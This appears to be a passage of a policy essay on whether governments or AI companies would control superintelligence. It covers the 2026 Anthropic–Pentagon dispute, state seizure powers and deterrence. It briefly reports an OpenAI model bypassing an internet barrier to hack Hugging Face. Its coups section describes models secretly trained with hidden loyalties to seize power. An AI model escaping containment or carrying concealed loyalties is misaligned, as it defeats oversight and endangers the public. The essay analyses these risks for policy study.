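The act would probably work best for obtaining computing power. A president could order a cloud company to serve a government project first, or try to reassign data centres from one developer to another, as in the slower ending of *AI 2027*. An order to supply an existing model would also look fairly ordinary. But the regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, or an order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. A developer could argue that a model without its safety training is a new product and that its limits on use are part of its usual terms. Officials could answer that they are ordering the same model and only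 want two sentences removed from the contract.

The regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it makes only for its own use and has never sold. This exception might cover the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI had in the autumn of 2026, which a government would want most. But the exception is weak, because officials can rewrite the regulations and might instead use their broader power to allocate facilities. No court has decided whether the act can force a company to retrain an AI.

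### Buying shares and taking over

In August 2025 the U.S. government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for the shares, mostly with grants it had already promised. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, so the stake gave it little direct control. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A veto over training runs or releases would give a government much more control over an AI developer than a stake like the one in Intel.

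Both companies formally agreed to these deals because they wanted something from the government. AI developers want export licences, power plants and exemptions from competition law, so officials have plenty to offer them too. A company that agrees under pressure may find it hard to challenge the deal in court later. When the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it demanded nearly 80 per cent of the company in return. A judge found in 2015 that the Fed had no power to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the rescue. An appeals court then ruled that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

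A president is most likely to lose in court when he takes over a company without its consent. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The executives stayed in their offices and ran the mills for the government. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

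Justice Robert Jackson argued, in the opinion that lawyers now cite most from the case, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

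A president who seized Anthropic by decree would have a similar problem. The company's lawyers would point out that Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The government would reply that a superintelligence is more urgent than a steel strike. It might win, because several justices in 1952 left open whether a president could do more in an emergency if Congress hadn't addressed the matter.

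If Congress agreed, the steel case would be little help to the company. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law, and the government ran them until 1920. The Constitution would still require fair compensation, including for trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. Compensation for a leading AI developer could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but officials can usually take property first and settle the price later.

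Even an unlawful seizure might succeed if it lasted long enough. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, even though the courts moved unusually fast. A top-ranked AI model typically loses first place sooner than that. The steel companies got their mills back as useful as before, but by the time an AI developer got its computers back, officials might have copied the weights and the code.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

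Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began over contract terms, but officials soon threatened much harsher measures. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the escalation in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and in July 2025 the department still awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

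That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but wanted to keep these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

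The department rejected both limits. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but he gave the company three days to give in. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

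Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This order was potentially the most damaging, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are also military contractors.

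Anthropic received a formal designation on 4 March. That morning, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei wrote in an email, "I think we are very close here". The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

| | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
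| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the designation, 26 March | Judges left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The government appealed the March order within a week (Anthropic, 2026). In the other case, the judges in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

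In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The 2010 law let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It did not let Hegseth ban Anthropic across the government or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. By then the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models. Lin noted that officials had been discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model throughout, which would be unusual if they suspected the company of sabotage. But she accepted that the department could choose another AI supplier whenever it liked.

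Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

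The appeals court in Washington sided with the government a month later, two votes to one. In the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote switch for turning Claude off, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the military would need new versions. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

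Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words like "sabotage", meant something deliberate and deceptive, and that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a supplier that was open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security too.

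Her warning seems right, and it applies to every frontier developer, because all of them shape their models through training. If the majority's reading stands, refusing contract terms can lead to a designation that costs a company other business as well. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars. The majority also let the department act before hearing Anthropic's objections because the department claimed the matter was urgent, and a government could claim the same about almost any dangerous model.

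The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts also disagreed about the government's motives, with Lin finding retaliation for speech and the Washington majority seeing a contract dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November,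 so the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the government's terms and survive, but it could not set terms for the military as a whole, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. The existence of several frontier developers made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, since the government didn't need to force it to agree, but also made the refusal less effective.

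The courts never had to decide whether the government can force a developer to cooperate, because Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but then blacklisted Anthropic instead. A blacklisting can hurt a company badly, but it doesn't give officials control over the company's research, its next training run or its weights. Amadori's prediction concerns that kind of control, in a case where the government cannot get what it wants from a competitor.

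### China's control over its companies

China's government can discipline a technology company with much less fear of losing in court. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped Ant Group, a financial company that Ma controlled, from selling about $34 billion of shares. They made Ant restructure, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of it. Regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

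The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, apparently against regulators' wishes. Within days, officials opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Also in 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

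China's government already has some of the powers over AI that Amodei wants the US government to have. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would give officials a say in where a company may send its best technology. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that it would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that developers had already made public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely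 exportable. The draft therefore leaves room for the open models that Chinese developers have used to win customers abroad.

China's officials also mostly used soft nationalisation. They disciplined Alibaba and Didi without taking ownership, and got a board seat at ByteDance with a 1 per cent stake. But Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the crackdown, and the government later tried to restore investors' confidence. In February 2025 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met private business leaders.

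A Chinese developer is therefore unlikely to be able to steer AI against its government's wishes, however good its models are. An American developer can sue, speak to the press and sometimes win, but these options protect it best against officials who act without Congress.

### Staff and tacit knowledge

A government that took over an AI developer could copy its weights in hours, but it might struggle to keep the staff. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and although the courts allow military conscription, drafting civilian researchers to train models would be unprecedented. California also doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many researchers are foreign citizens, who might fail a security check or go home. China has fewer of these limits, and press reports in 2025 said that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese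 developer, had to hand in their passports.

Staff matter because they know things nobody has written down, such as which warning signs in a training run to ignore. A state can lose this knowledge even if it owns everything else. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons agency needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material it had last made in the 1980s. Government auditors found in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The agency spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make Fogbank again.

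How much a government needs the developer's staff depends on what it wants to do. A fairly small team could use a finished model for surveillance or hacking, since the weights work without the people who trained them. To build the next model, or to understand why the current one misbehaves, the government would need many of the original researchers and would have to compete with private employers on pay.

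If a government took over an AI company, some researchers would probably stay because they were loyal to their colleagues or feared what less careful people would do with the models. Others might leave together, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Officials therefore have a practical reason to leave the company formally intact, with its salaries and shares, and to control it through contracts and board seats.

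Even tacit knowledge may become easier for a government to seize as AI takes over the research. A model that has helped design its successors may be able to explain methods that no employee wrote down, and whoever holds its weights has access to that knowledge.

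## Whether governments would act in time, and whether companies could resist

TikTok shows how long a government can take to make a company comply, even with the law on its side. In August 2020, President Trump first ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business. In April 2024, Congress passed a law to force the sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it nine months later. Trump then returned to office and put off enforcing it for a year while he arranged a deal, which closed in January 2026.

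The best case for the company-centred view starts from delays like this. Its defenders can accept that Washington has the power to shut down or take over any frontier developer. They only have to predict that officials will notice late, settle for mild measures and still be arguing when the company finishes.

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly the White House can respond to a new model. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking skills. The government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, and in early August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The first coercive step therefore took about two months, and a standing procedure took about four. Both would come early enough to matter in an 18-month takeoff, as in Gan's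 example. In a three-month takeoff, the controls would arrive two-thirds of the way through and the framework would arrive a month after the end.

### Why officials might be late

Congress is the slowest part of the American system. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, and Trump still opposed regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence". At the end of the month, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

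The president can act without Congress, but one phone call may be enough to stop him. In May 2026 the White House cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models before their release, about three hbefore the ceremony was due to start and with some company executives already flying to Washington. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, former White House AI adviser David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker order on 2 June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported that it gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

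Trump's remark about China is an example of what the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) described how companies and officials used this belief to oppose regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never took effect. Abiri argued that leads in AI don't last long enough to be worth the sacrifice, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

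By September 2026 several of these companies were asking for regulation, but Washington was in no hurry to provide it. Although the companies had helped to delay rules they didn't want, they couldn't get the regulation they asked for, which suggests that they don't run AI policy.

Officials also lack expertise. Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. After Anthropic previewed Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to understand what the model might do to banks. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that AI developers were driving both the pace of the technology and the policy debate about it.

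Anthropic chose to announce Mythos, but a company can also keep a model for its own research, and a review tied to releases doesn't cover that. Fully automated AI research would probably begin with such a model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept its August framework confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are preparing to control the companies or merely asking to see their models early.

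A government may also hesitate to punish a company whose products it relies on. The United States seems to have noticed this problem. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a new national security memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly, so that they depend less on any one vendor. This weakens any single company's position, but it wouldn't help much if all the developers resisted the same rule.

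In June 2026, an administration that opposed regulation on principle still blocked two of Anthropic's models, which counts against the view that the government will stay out. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a pattern of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. Officials who dislike rules may still be willing to give orders. The failure to pass a law is therefore weak evidence about whether the government would seize a superintelligence, because Amadori's hard takeover would not begin with legislation.

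### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed a one-page safety agreement. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" in the title is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of controls that companies should have:

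1. Internal controls track what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that fixes happen.

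The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to follow them regardless.

The accord is voluntary and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may make its models more capable. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

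Much of the accord wasn't new either. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that these practices don't always work. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face had bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the first of these break-ins.

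The president's meeting with AI executives is very strong evidence for the view that companies will decide how AI turns out. AI agents had been breaking into other people's computers all summer, and some of the executives wanted regulation. But the president praised their "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks treated the matter as settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, look optimistic and police themselves.

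Critics of the view can point out that the president called the meeting. The companies had been discussing a slowdown since July without agreeing on one, but six rivals signed a common document when the president wanted them to. Amodei signed although he had asked for much more, and he told reporters it was only "a start". A president who can get a weak agreement this easily could presumably get a stronger one if he wanted it. Five days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that included the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Amadori would notice that Trump chose an intelligence chief to lead it rather than the commerce secretary.

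The accord is good evidence of how the government treats AI companies when it sees them as a source of national pride, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat one it saw as a rival. The missing speed limit matters in either case, because in Gan's model a speed limit provides most of the benefit of a common rule.

### Bremmer and Walt on whether companies rival states

Scholars of international relations were arguing about the power of technology companies before ChatGPT existed. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the biggest companies had become geopolitical actors with a kind of sovereignty over digital space. After a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended a sitting president's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without an order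 from a court or government agency.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor known for his work on how states seek security, replied within weeks that these companies would not remake the global order. Each company has to operate on some state's territory. That state can tax, regulate or break up the company or arrest its executives, and it has the police and the army if the company resists.

Later events support Walt's view. Trump sued over the suspensions and won back the presidency. In 2025 Meta, X (formerly Twitter) and Google's YouTube settled with him for a total of almost $60 million.

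Bremmer has a better example in the war in Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army depended on Musk's Starlink satellites for communications. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and no Ukrainian general could overrule this military decision by a private citizen. But Starlink's home government is the United States, not Ukraine. The Pentagon later bought Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave American officials more say over how it worked.

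Bremmer and Walt are partly answering different questions. Companies do make many decisions that states used to make, as Bremmer says, especially when officials are slow or don't care. But when a powerful state cares a great deal, it usually wins, as Walt says. States would care about the future of the world, so Bremmer's claim isn't enough to support the company-centred view. For that view to hold, AI would have to give a company so much power that the advantages Walt lists no longer applied.

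### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a company can lose bargaining power with a government after it invests. Suppose a mining company is deciding whether to dig for copper in a poor country. It has money and expertise that the government needs, and it can go elsewhere, so it gets low taxes and few conditions. Then it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine, which it can't move. By now the government has learned how the business works and knows that the company would rather accept worse terms than abandon the mine, so it raises taxes, demands shares and may eventually take over the whole mine.

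In 1971, Chile's congress voted unanimously to fully nationalise the big copper mines that American companies had developed. The government then counted so much of the companies' past earnings as "excess profits", which it deducted from their compensation, that it offered nothing for the largest mines.

A data centre, like a mine, is hard to move once it is built. Before building one, an AI company can ask for cheap land, power and tax breaks, and threaten to choose another state or country. Afterwards, it has thousands of tonnes of equipment that depends on the local electricity supply. So the more a frontier developer builds, the weaker its bargaining position with governments should become, even though it looks more powerful each year.

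However, later research found that the bargain holds up better when technology changes quickly, because the host government keeps needing the company's next product. AI models fit this pattern well. A government that seized a copper mine could keep digging copper for decades, but a seized model soon falls behind, and the chips in a seized data centre age within a few years. The appeals court in Washington observed that the military would keep needing new versions of Claude.

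A frontier developer therefore has a weak bargaining position with the government over its buildings and a fairly strong one over its future research. If AI systems take over that research and the government can seize them along with the buildings, the developer's position on research becomes weak too.

### How the US government lost control of cryptography

Public cryptography is probably the best example of the American government trying hard to control a technology and largely failing. Until the 1970s, its National Security Agency (NSA) and a few foreign counterparts had most of the world's expertise in codes. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ found a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery quiet, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same basic idea only a few years later, in 1976.

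The next year an NSA employee warned an engineers' professional body that discussing such work at international meetings might break arms-export law, but the researchers went ahead. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials obtain a key with legal authorisation. Hardly anybody wanted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could bypass the government's access. By early 2000 the government had given up most of its export limits.

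The NSA lost control of the mathematics of encryption but could still read a great deal. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had worked to weaken encryption standards and to get at messages before or after they were encrypted.

This case supports the company-centred view less than it first seems to. The government lost because knowledge spread to everyone, and no company ended up in control either. Software and internet companies lobbied against the limits so they could sell secure products abroad, but their competitors benefited just as much.

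PGP was also much easier to spread than frontier AI. It fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a data center large enough to see in satellite photos. But once trained, the model is only a large file. How long governments can control AI may depend on how easy models become to copy and run.

### *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined what would make a plan for restraining AI unworkable. The institute wants governments to be able to halt AI, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the plan is a useful test because it spells out what control would require.

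States would ban AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. To enforce this, they would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Inspectors from rival countries would check that everyone complied. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to police than the use of a model. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. It may also be impossible to prove that anyone has deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines.

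Barnett rates how hard each kind of failure would be to reverse:

| What happens | Why it weakens control | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread through sales and smuggling | Inspectors can't find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | No single site is large enough to need monitoring | With difficulty |
| Algorithms become more efficient | Dangerous models need fewer chips | Almost impossible |
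| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Governments have to police its use as well | Almost impossible |
| Its weights leak, or the developer releases them | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses oppose limits | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against limits | Yes |
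| States refuse foreign inspectors | Nobody trusts an agreement | Yes |

Algorithmic efficiency may matter most, because it improves even if nobody smuggles or leaks anything. Estimates that Barnett cites suggest the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and nothing else changes. At the slower rate, it would take about 15 chips after eight years, while at the faster rate it would take about 28 after two years and a single chip would be enough after three. Progress is unlikely to stay so steady for so long, but the range shows how uncertain the deadline for governments to act is.

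Barnett counts the companies' political influence as reversible. A new president or a bad enough accident could end it quickly. Even so, it can do permanent damage if it delays governments while algorithms improve and chips spread. Five years of successful lobbying might be enough, even if the companies lost their influence in the sixth.

Barnett's argument is a problem for companies as well as governments. If 15 chips were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous AI, neither the state nor the leading company could stop everyone else from training one. The company would then have an even greater need for the pivotal act, or would need very good defences.

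Governments could also act too late to stop dangerous AI everywhere, which is the deadline Barnett is concerned with, but still in time to seize the leading company's best model. A government might be keener to do so once it had lost hope of stopping the other companies.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chip-making equipment in a few countries. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. These measures wouldn't slow AI development much today, and they would have been easier to agree on in September 2026 than a pause. Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that Barnett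 wants to track, signed the White House accord, but none of the four layers mentions chips.

### AI-enabled coups

A company that couldn't defeat its government openly might still take control of it from within. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, a coup may no longer depend on people who could refuse to take part.

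Davidson and his co-authors worried that leaders might openly build AI systems loyal to them personally. They also worried that a few people at a developer might secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped build its successors, the hidden loyalty could pass down to systems that the army later bought. Their third worry was that a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

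A company is best placed to use the second method. This would reverse Walt's argument, because whoever had trained the state's machines would hold its monopoly on force. The appeals court had a milder version of this fear when it upheld the label on Anthropic. For the method to work, the military would have to rely on AI that it couldn't properly inspect, and the plotters would have to keep the secret from colleagues, auditors and probably other AI systems. Buying from several vendors is a decent protection, because a loyalty hidden in one company's models wouldn't extend to the others' models.

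A head of state could also stage a coup, since he already commands the army and can order an AI system built to obey him alone. Davidson and his co-authors therefore wanted developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. Sharing access conflicts with the aims of both a company that wants to win alone and a state that wants to take its place.

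The research also makes the company-centred view less comforting for people who join a developer they trust. The strongest reply to the claim that governments will take over AI development is that a company might take over the government first. An employee would then have to trust both the chief executive's intentions and anyone able to secretly tamper with the training data.

### Whether the state should own the companies

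In 2026 commentators argued over whether the United States should nationalise its AI companies. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, predictably opposed it, having long argued that people should be able to try new technologies without asking permission first. The journalist Spencer Ackerman supported it, which was less predictable because he has spent much of his career reporting on abuses by American security agencies.

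Public ownership could end the race between American companies, which none of them can end alone. It would also let officials whom voters can remove decide how much risk to take. Basu reported that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can decide that the possible profit is worth the risk, but people who never bought shares bear it too.

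Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost the federal government around $3.4 trillion, almost half of what it spends in a year. The government would also own the companies it is supposed to regulate, and many researchers might leave.

The most serious objection comes from the research on coups. Hadshar and Davidson argued in 2024 that merging the West's leading AI efforts into one project would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate so much power. Today a president who wanted an AI for an unlawful purpose would have to find a willing company, and the others might expose the plan. If the government owned a single national project, he would only have to appoint its director. Ackerman's side would need to show how Congress, the courts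 and independent inspectors could prevent that.

These safeguards are more likely if nationalisation comes early and through legislation. Congress could then set the terms, debate who appoints whom and give auditors access, much as it did with atomic energy in 1946. If the government leaves the companies alone for years and then takes over in a panic, it will probably act in secret and add the safeguards later, if at all. So even people who agree with Thierer have a reason to want some rules in place before an emergency.

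## How rival governments change what a lead is worth

An American law on AI companies would not bind China. If an American project came close to superintelligence, China's government would have to decide how to respond. It would probably care little whether the project was public or private, since the US government could take over a private one at short notice.

A longer lead gives a careful company more time for safety work, but it also gives foreign governments more reason to steal the technology or wreck it. The company-centred race model includes only the first effect, so in that model a longer lead is always better.

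### How a foreign government could respond

A rival government's easiest response to a lead is to steal the model. A trained model is a file, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doubts that even strict security would reliably stop a capable state from copying it. A company could cut its computers off from the internet and watch its staff closely, but this might drive away talented researchers. It would also concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could destroy it.

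Soviet spies stole American secrets during the Second World War. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

A government that can't catch up by stealing might try to slow the leader down. Its hackers could corrupt a training run so that the model came out worse and nobody knew why, or shut off a data centre's cooling. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges while the control-room displays looked normal, but Iran replaced them and carried on.

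The next step up is to bomb data centres, power stations or chip factories. In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. No wider war followed, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

A government could also threaten war over the chip factories the leader depends on. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

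Finally, the rival could start a crash programme of its own. China's government has enough power over its companies to pool their chips and researchers, and it might hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of electricity. It could do this while also stealing from the leader.

Good security doesn't remove the danger. Katzke and Futerman point out that if spying works, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears, but if it fails, the rival may decide that an attack is the only way to avoid defeat.

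A company can improve its own security, but it can't shoot down a missile or threaten to retaliate. It would need its government for that, and officials who risk a war to protect a data centre will expect to decide what happens inside it. So a foreign threat could bring a developer under state control even if nobody in Washington had wanted to take it over.

### Sabotage deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wanted to turn this threat of attack into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined.

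1. A state that got superintelligence first might dominate all the others. If it lost control of the AI, everyone might die. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival.
2. So they would not sit and wait. They would spy on the project, sabotage it covertly, attack it openly with cyberweapons, bomb its data centres, and in the end threaten wider hostilities.
3. Large AI projects are easy to damage, and nobody is likely to make one secure against a superpower.
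4. If every government understands this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

Several measures would make the stand-off safer. Governments could tell each other in advance how they would escalate. They could put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and agree not to attack ordinary AI services. Inspections could reassure each side that the other had no dangerous project under way.

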